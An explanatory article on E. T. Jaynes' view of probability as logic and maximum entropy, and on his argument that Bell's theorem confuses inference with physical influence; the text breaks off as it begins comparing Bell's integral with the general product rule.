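# Jaynes' view of probability as logic, and whether it can support local realism

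## The Bell experiment and what local realism claims

Probability as logic is the view that a probability measures how strongly given information supports a proposition, so it describes what someone knows and need not describe randomness in nature. The American physicist E. T. Jaynes (1922–1998) spent much of his career developing this idea, and in 1989 he used it to attack the usual reading of Bell's theorem. The physicist John Bell first published the theorem in 1964. It concerns pairs of particles that experimenters measure far apart. Suppose a theory explains the results by hidden facts about the particles and lets no influence travel faster than light. Under some further assumptions that most physicists take for granted, such a theory cannot match all the predictions of quantum theory. This excluded position is usually called local realism. Jaynes held that Bell had confused logical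 inference with physical influence, and that the theorem therefore excluded less than people thought.

The dispute is about Bell's short proof concerning an experiment. The experiment developed from an argument that Albert Einstein and two colleagues published almost thirty years earlier.

### The argument of Einstein, Podolsky and Rosen

Einstein, Podolsky and Rosen (1935), in *Can Quantum-Mechanical Description of Physical Reality Be Considered Complete?*, argued that quantum theory leaves out part of what is real. They assumed that if someone can predict the value of a quantity with certainty, without disturbing the system, then something real corresponds to that quantity. They then imagined two particles that interact and separate, leaving their positions correlated and their momenta correlated. An experimenter can predict the second particle's position by measuring the first's position,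 or its momentum by measuring the first's momentum. They reasoned that neither measurement disturbs the second particle, since the two no longer interact, so its position and momentum must both be real. Quantum theory never assigns precise values to both, so they concluded that its description is incomplete.

Einstein and colleagues anticipated the objection that two quantities are real together only when someone can measure or predict both at once. They answered that the properties of the second particle would then depend on what an experimenter chose to do to the first, and that no reasonable definition of reality could allow this. *An Introduction to the Foundations and Interpretations of Quantum Mechanics* (McKeever and Nazir, 2026) presents the argument as a three-way conflict between the criterion of reality, the completeness of quantum theory, and locality (the principle that separated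 systems cannot influence each other instantaneously). Einstein resolved the conflict by giving up the claim that quantum theory is complete.

David Bohm recast the argument in 1951 in a form that is easier to test. A source emits two particles in the singlet state, a joint quantum state in which their spins are always opposite. The particles fly to two distant stations. At each station an experimenter chooses a setting, the direction along which to measure spin. The setting is a on the left and b on the right. The outcome, A on the left and B on the right, is either +1 or −1.

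If both experimenters choose the same direction, their outcomes are certain to be opposite. Someone who finds +1 on the left therefore knows, without touching the right-hand particle, that it will give −1 along that direction. The same holds for any direction, so by the 1935 reasoning the right-hand particle must already have a definite outcome for every measurement direction.

### What quantum theory predicts

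Let θ be the angle between the two settings. Quantum theory gives equal outcomes with probability sin²(θ/2) and opposite outcomes with probability cos²(θ/2). Each outcome alone has probability 1/2, whatever the setting at either station. The correlation E(a,b) is the average of the product AB, which is +1 when the outcomes agree and −1 when they differ:

E(a,b) = sin²(θ/2) − cos²(θ/2) = −cos θ

At 0° the correlation is −1, at 90° it is 0, and at 180° it is +1. An experimenter who watches only one station sees results as random as fair coin tosses, no matter what happens at the other station, so nobody can send a message this way. The correlation appears only when someone compares the two records.

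A local theory can easily explain the perfect opposition at equal settings, though popular accounts often present it as the mystery. Bell gave one such model in *On the Einstein Podolsky Rosen Paradox* (1964). Each pair of particles shares a direction λ, which varies at random from pair to pair. The left station records +1 if its setting lies within 90° of λ, and −1 otherwise. The right station applies the same rule to its own setting and reverses the sign. Neither result depends on anything at the other station. If θ is the angle between the settings in radians, the correlation is −1 + 2θ/π, which agrees with quantum theory at 0°, 90° and 180° but not in between. At 45°, the model gives −0.5 and quantum theory gives about −0.71. Bell showed that no local model can match quantum theory at every angle.

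### The assumptions behind the theorem

To cover every such model at once, Bell used a hidden variable, λ, to represent whatever facts about the particles and apparatus, beyond the quantum state, help determine the outcomes. The proof does not restrict the nature of λ, which can be one number or a set of functions. In its general form, the theorem needs three assumptions about how λ, the settings and the outcomes are related.

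The factorization condition is

P(A,B|a,b,λ) = P(A|a,λ) P(B|b,λ)

Given λ, the probability of each outcome depends only on the setting at its own station, not on the distant setting or outcome. This condition allows for chance, because P(A|a,λ) can lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The usual argument for it is that correlations have causes and that causes do not act faster than light, though Jaynes disputed whether that reasoning supports the condition.

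Setting independence is the assumption that P(λ|a,b) = P(λ), meaning that the settings a and b carry no information about the hidden variable λ. Del Santo and Gisin (2026) point out in *Quantum Foundations Beyond Bell's Theorem* that, by Bayes' theorem, this is equivalent to P(a,b|λ) = P(a,b), so knowing λ would not help anyone guess which settings the experimenters will choose. This is why the assumption is also called free choice.

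The remaining assumption is that every measurement has exactly one outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bell's Theorem* (2004) notes that this assumption does not hold in many-worlds interpretations of quantum theory, where all the possible outcomes occur.

These assumptions are consistent with one another. DeBrota and List (2026) observe in *A Heptalemma for Quantum Mechanics* that a system of classical billiard balls can satisfy all of them. The theorem does not rule out all hidden-variable theories either. The de Broglie–Bohm theory gives particles definite positions at all times and reproduces the quantum predictions, but it violates factorization because the setting at one station affects the result at the other.

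Physicists have used the phrase "local realism" in different senses, which has caused trouble. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, John Clauser and Abner Shimony meant in 1978 that an external world exists and has definite properties whether or not anyone observes it, while David Mermin meant in 1980 that each possible measurement has a predetermined result. Factorization already allows chance in the outcomes, and the limit on the correlations still follows, so allowing chance does not save locality, though readers who have Mermin's sense in mind may suppose it does. Del Santo and Gisin call the phrase potentially misleading because it suggests that "realism" is a separate and clear-cut premise alongside locality. The broad sense is the relevant one for Jaynes, in which real facts, possibly hidden, explain the outcomes and no influence travels faster than light.

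### Why the limit is 2

The simplest derivation of the limit uses an inequality that Clauser, Michael Horne, Shimony and Richard Holt published in 1969, now known by their initials as CHSH. Let the left experimenter choose between two settings, a and a′, and the right experimenter between b and b′. Suppose first that λ fixes every outcome. For each pair of particles there are then four numbers: A and A′, the results that the left station would give for a and a′, and B and B′, the results that the right station would give for b and b′. Each of them is +1 or −1. Now consider

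A(B − B′) + A′(B + B′)

If B and B′ are equal, the first bracket is 0 and the second is +2 or −2. If they differ, the first bracket is +2 or −2 and the second is 0. The whole expression is therefore always +2 or −2. Multiplying it out and averaging over many pairs gives the CHSH value

S = E(a,b) − E(a,b′) + E(a′,b) + E(a′,b′)

An average of numbers that are each +2 or −2 cannot lie outside that range, so S lies between −2 and 2.

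The derivation assumes locality when it gives A a single value for setting a. If the left result could change with the right-hand setting, A could have one value with b and another with b′, and the brackets would no longer combine. The derivation assumes setting independence when it takes the average. No experimenter can measure along a and a′ at once, so each of the four correlations comes from a different batch of particle pairs. Their sum can be treated as the average of one expression only if λ has the same distribution in all four batches.

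The argument still holds when λ fixes only probabilities. We replace A and the other three values by their averages for a given λ, which lie between −1 and 1. Factorization makes the average of each product equal the product of the averages. The absolute value of the expression is then at most |B − B′| + |B + B′|, which equals twice the larger of |B| and |B′| and so cannot exceed 2.

Quantum theory exceeds the local realist bound. *Gull's theorem revisited* (Gill, 2022) gives the standard angles, which are 0° and 90° on the left and 45° and 135° on the right. Three of the four left-right pairs are 45° apart, and the fourth is 135° apart.

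| Left setting | Right setting | Angle between them | Chance of equal outcomes, quantum | Correlation, quantum | Correlation, Bell's local model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 45° | 45° | 0.146 | −0.707 | −0.5 |
| 0° | 135° | 135° | 0.854 | +0.707 | +0.5 |
| 90° | 45° | 45° | 0.146 | −0.707 | −0.5 |
| 90° | 135° | 45° | 0.146 | −0.707 | −0.5 |

With the minus sign on the pair 0° and 135°, the quantum correlations give S = −4 × 0.707 = −2√2, or about −2.83. Swapping the labels +1 and −1 at one station reverses the sign, so physicists quote only the size, 2√2. Bell's model gives exactly 2, the most that any local model can reach. Boris Tsirelson proved in 1980 that 2√2 is the most that any quantum state can reach. Experiments with real particles have confirmed values above 2.

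### The same limit as a game

The inequality has an equivalent form as a game that involves no physics. Cleve, Høyer and colleagues (2010) describe it in *Consequences and Limits of Nonlocal Strategies*. Two separated players cooperate but cannot communicate. A referee sends each of them a question, 0 or 1, chosen at random, and each replies with 0 or 1. The players win by giving different answers if both questions are 1, and the same answer otherwise. They may agree on any plan beforehand.

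A plan without quantum particles specifies each player's answer to question 0 and to question 1. To win every time, the left player's answer to 0 must match both of the right player's answers, and the left player's answer to 1 must match the right player's answer to 0. All four answers are then equal. But when both questions are 1, the players' answers must differ, so every plan fails in at least one of the four cases. The best plans, such as always answering 0, win 75% of the time. Tossing coins to choose among plans does not help, because the resulting win rate is an average of the plans' win rates, none of which exceeds 75%.

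Players who share singlet pairs can do better. The left player measures at 90° for question 0 and at 0° for question 1. The right player measures at 45° for question 0 and at 135° for question 1, then reports the opposite of the outcome. The table shows that they win with probability 0.854 whichever questions they receive. Cleve and colleagues give the exact figure as cos²(π/8) and note that no quantum strategy can improve on it. *Nonlocal Games Through Communication Complexity and Quantum Cryptography* (2025) gives the general chance of winning as 1/2 + S/8, so S = 2 corresponds to 75% and S = 2√2 to about 85%.

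### Fine's theorem

The plan with four entries illustrates a more general fact that the philosopher Arthur Fine proved in 1982. A local model for the experiment exists exactly when there is a single joint probability distribution over all four possible outcomes, P(A,A′,B,B′), from which the probabilities for the four measurable pairs follow by summing.

A local model exists exactly when such a joint distribution does. Given the joint distribution, let λ be the list of four values, and let each station's outcome be the entry for its own setting. This gives a deterministic local model. Conversely, for any local model, multiplying the four single-station probabilities for each λ and averaging over λ gives a joint distribution with the correct probabilities for each pair of settings, one at each station.

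Fine also showed that the CHSH inequalities are a complete test. There are eight, because the minus sign can stand in front of any of the four correlations and each sum has an upper and a lower limit. Gill states that these inequalities, together with the requirement that the statistics at one station do not depend on the setting at the other, are necessary and sufficient for a local model. The short argument about four numbers proves necessity. Sufficiency is harder to see. Halliwell (2014), in *Two Proofs of Fine's Theorem*, proves it geometrically for the case in which each outcome alone has probability 1/2. He takes a model with the same straight-line correlation as Bell's and shows that, for any four correlations that satisfy all eight inequalities, one can choose four directions in space whose angles reproduce them.

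For the singlet state at the angles in the table, then, quantum theory gives consistent probabilities for each of the four pairs of outcomes, but no joint distribution over the whole set reproduces them. In the game, any list of four values satisfies at most three of the four winning conditions, so under a joint distribution the four winning probabilities could add up to at most 3. The quantum probabilities add up to 4 × 0.854, or about 3.4.

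### Bell's two theorems

Bell proved the result twice, from different premises, which Wiseman (2014) distinguishes in *The Two Bell's Theorems of John Bell*. The 1964 theorem assumes determinism, meaning that λ and the settings fix each outcome, and locality, meaning that the distant setting does not affect the probability of a result. The 1976 theorem assumes only local causality, meaning that, given λ and the local setting, neither the distant setting nor the distant outcome changes the probability of a result. For this experiment, local causality amounts to the factorization condition.

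Ordinary quantum theory, with nothing added to the quantum state, shows how the premises differ. It satisfies locality in the 1964 sense, because B = +1 has probability 1/2 whatever the left experimenter measures. It violates local causality, because when the settings are equal and the left outcome is +1, the probability that B = +1 drops from 1/2 to 0.

Bell later insisted that his 1964 paper had derived determinism from locality, by the argument of Einstein, Podolsky and Rosen, rather than assuming it. Maudlin (2014) agrees in *What Bell Did*, and attributes the widespread misunderstanding of the theorem to a failure to appreciate the 1935 argument. Wiseman replies that Bell's paper defines locality only as independence from the distant setting, and that determinism does not follow from this, since ordinary quantum theory is local in that sense but not deterministic. Determinism does follow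 if the premise is factorization. Let p and q be the probabilities, given λ, of +1 on the left and on the right when the settings are equal. The outcomes are never equal, so pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = 0. Both terms must be zero, so one of the probabilities is 1 and the other is 0. Both sides can accept this mathematics, so their dispute is over what Bell meant by locality in 1964.

The two theorems exclude the same correlations, because Fine's construction turns any locally causal model into a deterministic local one. But physicists who start from the 1964 version tend to give up determinism and keep locality, while those who start from the 1976 version conclude that nature violates local causality.

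Neither version specifies what a probability is. Gill lets the physicist think of probabilities as either Bayesian degrees of belief or long-run frequencies, and treats the choice as irrelevant to the theorem. Jaynes thought the choice was decisive. When learning the left outcome changes the probability of B = +1 from 1/2 to 0, someone who regards probabilities as states of knowledge sees an ordinary inference, which requires no influence between the stations. The arithmetic of four numbers is the same under any interpretation of probability, so treating every probability as a state of knowledge could loosen the bound of 2 only by undermining the factorization condition or setting independence.

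## Jaynes' theory: probability as logic and the maximum-entropy rule

Jaynes' theory consists of laws for reasoning with probabilities and a rule for assigning them. Jaynes took the laws from the American physicist Richard Cox, who argued in 1946 that any consistent way of measuring plausibility must obey the ordinary rules of probability. In 1957 he added his own rule for assigning probabilities, maximum entropy. Critics have weakened the case for maximum entropy more than the case for Cox's argument, and Bell's proof relies only on the laws Cox derived.

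### Cox's derivation

Ordinary logic deals with propositions that are certainly true or false. Cox wanted to extend it to propositions that the available information makes only more or less plausible. He required plausibility to be a real number that depends on the proposition and the information about it. It also had to respect common sense, so that logically equivalent propositions have the same plausibility. Finally, all ways of working out a plausibility had to give the same answer.

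Write (A|C) for the plausibility of A given C. Cox assumed that the plausibility of "A and B" depends only on how plausible B is, and on how plausible A is once we grant B:

(AB|C) = F[(B|C), (A|BC)]

Consistency restricts the unknown function F. Someone who wants the plausibility of "A and B and C", given D, can join B to C first or A to B first. Let x = (C|D), y = (B|CD) and z = (A|BCD). The two routes agree only if

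F[F(x,y), z] = F[x, F(y,z)]

Multiplication satisfies this equation. Cox showed that, if F is smooth and increasing, every other solution is multiplication on a different scale. There is always some function w that converts plausibilities into numbers that multiply:

w(AB|C) = w(B|C) w(A|BC)

Joining a certain proposition to B must leave B's plausibility unchanged, so certainty has the value 1. By convention impossibility has the value 0.

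Cox then assumed that the plausibility of "not A" depends only on that of A. Denying a proposition twice must restore the original value, and the result must also fit the multiplication rule. These conditions force the sum of wᵐ(A) and wᵐ(not A) to equal 1, for some positive number m. Writing P for wᵐ gives

P(AB|C) = P(B|C) P(A|BC)

P(A|C) + P(not A|C) = 1

These are the product rule and the sum rule. "A and B" means the same as "B and A", so we can write the product rule in either order, and setting the two versions equal gives Bayes' theorem:

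P(A|BC) = P(A|C) P(B|AC) / P(B|C)

The derivation does not refer to repeated trials or physical randomness, so Jaynes held that the same rules apply to a single event, a past event, or a hypothesis about hidden causes.

### Halpern's counterexample

In 1999, the computer scientist Joseph Halpern found a gap in Cox's proof. The proof needs the equation for F to hold for all values of x, y and z in a continuous range, but consistency guarantees it only for values that some actual set of propositions produces. Finitely many propositions produce only finitely many such values, so F can violate the equation at other values. Halpern constructed a finite example that meets Cox's stated requirements, although no change of scale turns its plausibilities into probabilities.

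Mathematicians have closed the gap by adding assumptions. Some require the plausibilities to fill the range densely, which excludes finite domains. Stefan Arnborg and Gunnar Sjödin kept finite domains but required that a reasoner can always split a case into finer ones without changing the plausibilities already assigned. Jaynes could accept this requirement with little difficulty. Someone reasoning about a die could also consider the position of an unrelated spinning pointer, and a logic should not break down when we add an irrelevant proposition.

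Other critics, including the statistician Glenn Shafer and the philosopher Mark Colyvan, have challenged Cox's premises. The assumption that a single number can express any degree of plausibility is substantial, and someone who prefers to use a range of values need not accept it. Cox's theorem, once repaired, therefore shows that anyone who measures plausibility by a single number, as Jaynes and Bell both did, should use probability theory.

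### Knowledge and frequency

Jaynes distinguishes probability from frequency in *Clearing Up Mysteries*, the 1989 paper that also contains his attack on Bell. A frequency is a fact about the world that people measure or estimate, such as a die landing on six in 30% of a million tosses. The probability of a six on the next toss depends on what we know, so two people with different information can assign different values without either making a mistake.

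Jaynes used the term "mind projection fallacy" for treating a feature of our knowledge as a feature of the world. One form is supposing that "one's own ignorance signifies some kind of indecision on the part of Nature". He thought quantum physics was full of such reasoning. As a student, for instance, he had heard that a particle has high kinetic energy because its momentum is unknown, as if the particle's energy depended on what physicists know.

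The mind projection fallacy is real, but naming it does not show that someone has committed it. A coin toss looks random only because we do not know the coin's exact speed and spin, and we know from mechanics that these are the missing facts. The local realist claim is that such facts also exist for the outcome of a spin measurement, and Bell's theorem constrains that claim.

### Inference about the past

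Jaynes illustrated the difference between inference and physical prediction with sugar dissolved in water. If the solution is stronger on the left, sugar drifts to the right until the concentration is even. Yet the water knocks each sugar molecule leftward as often as rightward, and in a dilute solution a sugar molecule almost never meets another, so the difference in concentration doesn't affect its motion. Calculating its average velocity from the forces alone therefore gives zero.

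Jaynes argued that this calculation answers the wrong question. The equations of motion do not require the molecules to drift. The useful question is how they are probably moving, given everything we know, including where the sugar was earlier. Let x be a molecule's present position and σ² the average squared distance that it wanders in a time τ. Our best estimate of its position a time τ from now is x. Our best estimate of its position a time τ ago is not x, because more molecules started on the left. If n(z) is the concentration at position z, Bayes' theorem gives

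P(z|x) ∝ n(z) exp[−(z − x)²/2σ²]

Here the concentration serves as the prior for the earlier position z. Setting the derivative of the logarithm to zero gives the most probable earlier position:

z = x + σ² d(ln n)/dx

This lies on the side where the sugar was more concentrated. The molecule's estimated velocity over the whole interval is (x − z)/2τ, and multiplying by n gives the flow of sugar:

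J = −(σ²/2τ) dn/dx

This is the standard law of diffusion, and σ²/2τ is Einstein's formula for the diffusion coefficient, which he derived by a more roundabout argument.

The same reasoning applies to a smaller case, in which a left-hand cell holds 200 molecules, a right-hand cell holds 100, and the cell between them is empty. Each molecule is equally likely to jump left or right, so about 100 from the left and 50 from the right land in the middle. A molecule there has probability 2/3 of having come from the left, though its next jump is equally likely to go either way. The 2/3 comes from the starting numbers, and no force pushed the molecule to the right.

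The calculation also relies on a physical assumption, that the knocks a molecule receives do not depend on where it started. In a film of the process run backwards, sugar would gather where it was already concentrated. The knocks would be related to the starting positions in exactly the way needed to bring the sugar together, and Jaynes' formula would give the wrong direction of flow. The probabilities describe knowledge, but they lead to correct predictions only if that knowledge includes the right facts about what influences what.

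### Deriving the maximum-entropy distribution

Cox's rules derive probabilities from other probabilities but do not supply the initial ones. In *Prior Probabilities*, Jaynes (1968) described the arbitrariness of priors as an old problem that left decision theory without a satisfactory logical foundation. He offered the maximum-entropy rule as one step towards solving it.

The rule uses the measure of uncertainty that Claude Shannon had introduced in his theory of communication in 1948. For probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the entropy is

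H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

The entropy H is zero when one case is certain and reaches its largest value, ln n, when all n cases are equally probable. Suppose we know the average F of a quantity that has the value fᵢ in case i. Jaynes' rule is to choose the probabilities with the largest H among those that add up to 1 and give the average F. A distribution with lower entropy would express information we do not have.

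The method of Lagrange multipliers finds this distribution. We subtract each constraint from H with an unknown multiplier, α or β:

L = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ − α(Σ pᵢ − 1) − β(Σ pᵢfᵢ − F)

Setting the derivative with respect to each pᵢ to zero gives

−ln pᵢ − 1 − α − βfᵢ = 0

so each pᵢ is proportional to e^(−βfᵢ). Since the probabilities must add up to 1,

pᵢ = e^(−βfᵢ)/Z, where Z = Σ e^(−βfᵢ)

The known average then determines β through −d(ln Z)/dβ = F. The entropy has only one peak, so this solution is the maximum. If we know no average, the rule gives every case probability 1/n.

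When f is energy, β is the inverse temperature and the formula is the Boltzmann distribution, which physicists had long used for systems in thermal equilibrium. In his 1957 papers, Jaynes presented this distribution as the best inference from a known average energy, whereas earlier physicists had tried to derive it from how molecules move over long periods.

In 1962, Graham Wallis suggested to Jaynes a way to justify the maximum-entropy rule without mentioning information. Wallis imagined dividing the total probability into N small equal pieces, throwing them at random into n boxes, one for each possible case, and discarding any result that violates the constraint. The number of ways to get N₁ pieces in the first box, N₂ in the second and so on is N!/(N₁!N₂!…Nₙ!). For large N, the logarithm of this number is close to N times the entropy. Of the distributions that satisfy the constraint, the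 one with the largest entropy is therefore the one that random throwing produces most often. The argument assumes that every box is equally likely to receive a piece, so it already treats the n cases alike.

### The die that averages 4.5

Jaynes' best-known example comes from lectures he gave at Brandeis University in 1962. Someone has tossed a die a very large number of times and reports an average of 4.5 spots, where a fair die would give 3.5. Jaynes asks what probability we should assign to each face on the next toss.

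Let x = e^(−β), so that the probability of face k is proportional to xᵏ. The average is 4.5 if the sum of (k − 4.5)xᵏ over the six faces is zero. Dividing by x and doubling gives

3x⁵ + x⁴ − x³ − 3x² − 5x − 7 = 0

The positive solution is x ≈ 1.449, so each face is about 1.45 times as probable as the face with one fewer spot. The six probabilities, from one spot to six, are 0.054, 0.079, 0.114, 0.165, 0.240 and 0.347.

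Many other distributions also average 4.5. For example, a die that lands only on 4 and 5, equally often, has an entropy of 0.69, compared with 1.61 for Jaynes' answer. In Wallis' picture with 100 pieces of probability, there are more than 10³⁶ times as many ways to produce Jaynes' distribution as this one. Someone who knows only the average has no reason to rule out faces 1, 2, 3 and 6.

### What a failed prediction reveals

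Maximum-entropy predictions can be wrong because the known constraints may leave out real influences. Jaynes regarded such failures as the method's most valuable results, because they show that relevant information was missing. He compared rejecting a Bayesian calculation for a wrong prediction to disconnecting a fire alarm because the bell keeps ringing.

In 1978 Jaynes had applied the rule to real data, 20,000 tosses of a die that the Swiss astronomer Rudolf Wolf recorded in the nineteenth century. The average was 3.598. With that average as the only constraint, the rule gives faces 3 and 4 probabilities of 0.164 and 0.169. Those faces came up in only 0.145 and 0.142 of the tosses, a difference much too large to be chance. Jaynes inferred that, besides having an off-centre weight, the die was slightly longer along the axis through faces 3 and 4, which made it land on those faces less often.

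This attitude makes the rule hard to refute, because a wrong prediction always counts against the information used to make it. The attitude is reasonable when further information can correct the prediction, as it did for Wolf's die.

### The quantum version

In the second of his 1957 papers Jaynes extended the rule to quantum theory. A density matrix, ρ, is the mathematical object from which physicists calculate the probabilities of all measurements on a system. The average of a quantity with operator F is Tr(ρF), where Tr, the trace, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. If experiments have given us averages for several quantities F₁, F₂ and so on, Jaynes' rule is to choose the ρ that reproduces them and has the largest value of −Tr(ρ ln ρ), the quantum counterpart of H. The solution has the same form as before:

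ρ = exp(−β₁F₁ − β₂F₂ − …)/Z

Suppose we know only that a particle's spin, measured vertically as +1 or −1, averages 0.6. The maximum-entropy rule then gives a probability of 0.8 for +1 and 0.2 for −1. For any horizontal direction, about which we know nothing, it gives each outcome a probability of 1/2.

For two particles, let c be the average of the sum of the products of their spins along three perpendicular axes. In quantum theory, c lies between −3 and 1. If c is all we know, Jaynes' rule gives the correlation (c/3) cos θ for settings at an angle θ. When c = −3, this is −cos θ, the singlet correlation. The cosine comes from the quantum operators and the trace formula, which we assume when we apply the rule, so the rule does not derive the correlation from ignorance.

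The singlet state also raises a difficulty for the view that ρ simply describes incomplete knowledge. Its entropy is zero, so by this measure no information is missing, yet each outcome of a spin measurement on either particle still has probability 1/2. Anyone who also attributes this uncertainty to ignorance must look for the missing facts outside the density matrix, in hidden variables.

### Averages as constraints and averages as data

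The die problem is ambiguous between an observed average and an expected value, and this ambiguity has caused much of the trouble with maximum entropy. The average of 4.5 was observed, and Bayesians normally handle observations through Bayes' theorem. Jaynes instead required his probabilities to give an expected value of 4.5. Uffink (1996), in *The constraint rule of the maximum entropy principle*, found Jaynes' argument for this step unsatisfactory and showed that other ways of turning data into constraints lead to very different probabilities.

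Van Enk (2014), in *The Brandeis Dice Problem & Statistical Mechanics*, solved the problem by Bayesian updating to see how much the choice matters. He assumed the die has an unknown chance of landing on each face and gave equal prior weight to every possible set of six chances. Learning the average of very many tosses then eliminates every set whose average differs from it. The probability of a face is its average chance over the sets that remain, and the spread of those chances gives an error bar.

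| Face | Maximum entropy, average 4.5 | Bayesian updating, average 4.5 | Error bar on updating, average 4.5 | Bayesian updating, average 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.054 | 0.062 | 0.050 | 0.141 |
| 2 | 0.079 | 0.078 | 0.062 | 0.166 |
| 3 | 0.114 | 0.103 | 0.083 | 0.193 |
| 4 | 0.165 | 0.153 | 0.125 | 0.193 |
| 5 | 0.240 | 0.262 | 0.146 | 0.166 |
| 6 | 0.347 | 0.342 | 0.196 | 0.141 |

For an average of 4.5, the methods nearly agree, and the differences are small compared with the error bars. More surprisingly, for an average of 3.5 (last column), maximum entropy gives every face a probability of 1/6, or 0.167, but updating favours the middle faces.

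The error bars matter when betting on more than one toss. The probability of two sixes in a row is 0.342² + 0.196², or about 0.155. Squaring the updated probability of a six gives only 0.117, because it does not count the first six as evidence that the die favours sixes. Jaynes acknowledged that his solution applies only to a single toss, not to frequencies.

Foley and Scharfenaker (2024), in *Bayesian Inference and the Principle of Maximum Entropy*, use direct observations in the likelihood, the probability of the data under each hypothesis, and use information about expected values to restrict the prior. Caticha (2012), in *Entropic Inference*, also distinguishes a sample average from an expected value, although he defends maximum entropy. One can compute the average of the squares or the cubes from the same data, and the data alone do not determine which average to use as the constraint.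 In a large sample, the average can stand in for the expected value, but only if we already know that this quantity is the relevant one.

### The Friedman–Shimony objection

In 1971 the philosopher Kenneth Friedman and Abner Shimony, who had co-written the CHSH paper two years earlier, argued that maximum entropy clashes with the laws of probability that Jaynes himself accepted. Caticha's example of a three-sided die makes the argument easy to follow. With no information beyond the number of faces, the rule gives each face 1/3. If we then learn that the expected number of spots is r, the rule gives face 2 the probability

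p₂ = 1/(1 + e^β + e^(−β))

where β depends on r. This equals 1/3 when r is 2 and is smaller for every other value. If r is 2.5, for example, p₂ is 0.268.

The laws of probability require our present probability for face 2 to equal the average of the values we might adopt after learning r, weighted by how probable we think each r is. None of those values exceeds 1/3, so their average can equal 1/3 only if we are already certain that r will be 2. Someone who claims to know nothing about the die would therefore have to be certain of its expected value. By the same reasoning, someone completely ignorant about a physical system would have to be certain that its temperature is infinite.

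Shimony (1973), in *Comment on the Interpretation of Inductive Probabilities*, extended the result to any system with at least three different energies. When e^(−βE)/Z is averaged over our uncertainty about β and plotted against the energy E, the curve bends upward everywhere unless β is certainly zero. Such a curve can reach a given height at most twice, so it cannot equal 1/n at three energies. Shimony also showed that, for an ordinary die, concluding that β is certainly zero would mean giving zero probability to a large range of positions for its centre of mass, though we know nothing about how the maker weighted it.

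Tribus and Motroni (1972), in *Comments on the Paper "Jaynes's Maximum Entropy Prescription and Probability Theory"*, replied that there was no inconsistency. In their view, "the expected value is the middle one" and "I have no reason to prefer any value" lead to the same distribution because they mean the same thing. Friedman (1973), in *Replies to Tribus and Motroni and to Gage and Hestenes*, answered that the two statements are equivalent only for someone who already accepts Jaynes' rule. The first gives positive information about the system, while the second reports a lack of it. Friedman was right, because a person who has tossed a die a million times and found an average of 3.5 knows something that a person who has never seen it tossed does not.

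Jaynes' own reply, published in 1978, was stronger. He argued that a statement about an expected value describes a probability distribution, not an event, so it cannot serve as the condition in Bayes' theorem that the averaging argument needs. But this reply creates a problem for his treatment of the Brandeis die. The average of a long run of tosses is an event, so by the same reasoning it belongs in Bayes' theorem, yet Jaynes had used it as a constraint.

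Caticha offers a better defence, based on the fact that the argument singles out the number of spots. If we relabel the faces in rotation, the same reasoning lowers the probability of face 1 instead. Someone who knows nothing about the die has no reason to prefer one labelling, so they should impose no constraint and keep 1/3 for each face. But if they know that the number of spots matters for this die, even without knowing its expected value, they can consistently give face 2 less than 1/3. This removes the contradiction, but it limits the rule to cases where we know in advance which averages are relevant. For a gas in thermal equilibrium, we know from physics that energy is the relevant quantity.

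In *Some random observations* (1985), Jaynes predicted that the difficulties in the literature would "disappear automatically in time". The difficulties remain, but work on the rule has continued. Caticha treats Bayes' theorem and Jaynes' rule as special cases of a more general method, which changes an existing distribution only as much as new information requires. In *Where do we stand on maximal entropy?* (2024), Williamson argues that the principle must be generalised to handle first-order logic, which includes statements using "all" and "some".

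### The reference measure

Continuous quantities raise a further problem. Suppose we know only that x lies between 0 and 1. If we replace the sum in the entropy by an integral, the rule gives a uniform distribution, so x has probability 1/2 of being below 1/2. But if we describe the same situation by y = x², which also lies between 0 and 1, the rule makes y uniform. Since x is below 1/2 exactly when y is below 1/4, the same event now has probability 1/4.

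Jaynes corrected the formula in the 1960s by including a reference measure, m(x):

H = −∫ p(x) ln[p(x)/m(x)] dx

This version gives the same answer in any variable, as long as we convert m along with p. With no constraints, the answer is m, normalized. The rule therefore cannot supply m, which has to express what we believe before we use any constraint. Jaynes proposed using symmetry to choose m. For example, if nothing distinguishes one direction in space from another, m should give equal weight to equal areas of a sphere. But many problems have no such symmetry, or have several that conflict.

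The problem remains even when we can count the cases, because we still have to decide what to count. Van Enk applied maximum entropy to the unknown chances of the Brandeis die, with a uniform measure over them, and obtained a probability of 0.380 for a six instead of 0.347. He also reports the philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld's observation that including the side faces visible after each toss changes the answer, though they seem irrelevant.

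Choosing a measure is harder still for Bell's hidden variable λ, because Bell left its nature open. Different measures would lead a follower of Jaynes to different distributions over λ, but under Bell's assumptions none of these distributions can raise the CHSH bound.

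## Jaynes' argument that Bell confused inference with influence

Anyone who wants to keep local realism therefore has to reject one of Bell's assumptions. Jaynes tried to do this in a talk at a meeting on Bayesian methods in Cambridge, England, in August 1988. He published the talk the next year as *Clearing Up Mysteries*. He accepted setting independence but challenged the factorization condition and the range of theories that Bell had considered.

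### Einstein on reality, Bohr on information

Einstein held that quantum theory is incomplete, and Niels Bohr, his main opponent, held that it is complete. Jaynes thought both were right because they were answering different questions. Einstein asked what exists and what happens to it, and a theory that gives only probabilities leaves part of that out. Bohr asked what people can know and predict, and he answered the 1935 argument in those terms. Quantum theory correctly predicts what follows from measuring the first particle's position or its momentum, and nobody can measure both on the same pair, so Bohr considered the theory complete.

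Jaynes wanted physical laws to describe what causes what, and probability theory to describe what people can infer. He complained that the Copenhagen interpretation, the standard reading of quantum theory that grew out of Bohr's work, scrambles the two "into a nasty omelette". For example, physicists use the same mathematics to calculate the colours of light an atom emits and the probability of a measurement result. The colours are facts about the atom, but Jaynes took the probability to be a statement about our information. He thought separating the two would require a different set of variables, which he did not claim to have found.

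Jaynes only partly agreed with Bohr. Bohr had assumed that experimenters cannot measure what quantum theory cannot predict. Jaynes saw this as another case of the mind projection fallacy, since experimenters may be able to measure things that one theory fails to predict. He also wanted to know what really happens when an atom emits light, a question that Bohr's followers discouraged.

### The step from the product rule to Bell's integral

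For theories with a hidden variable, Bell had written the probability of a pair of outcomes as

P(A,B|a,b) = ∫ P(A|a,λ) P(B|b,λ) P(λ) dλ

Jaynes compared this with what the laws of probability give when we assume nothing about physics:

P(A,B|a,b) = ∫ P(A,B|a,b,λ) P(λ|a,b) dλ

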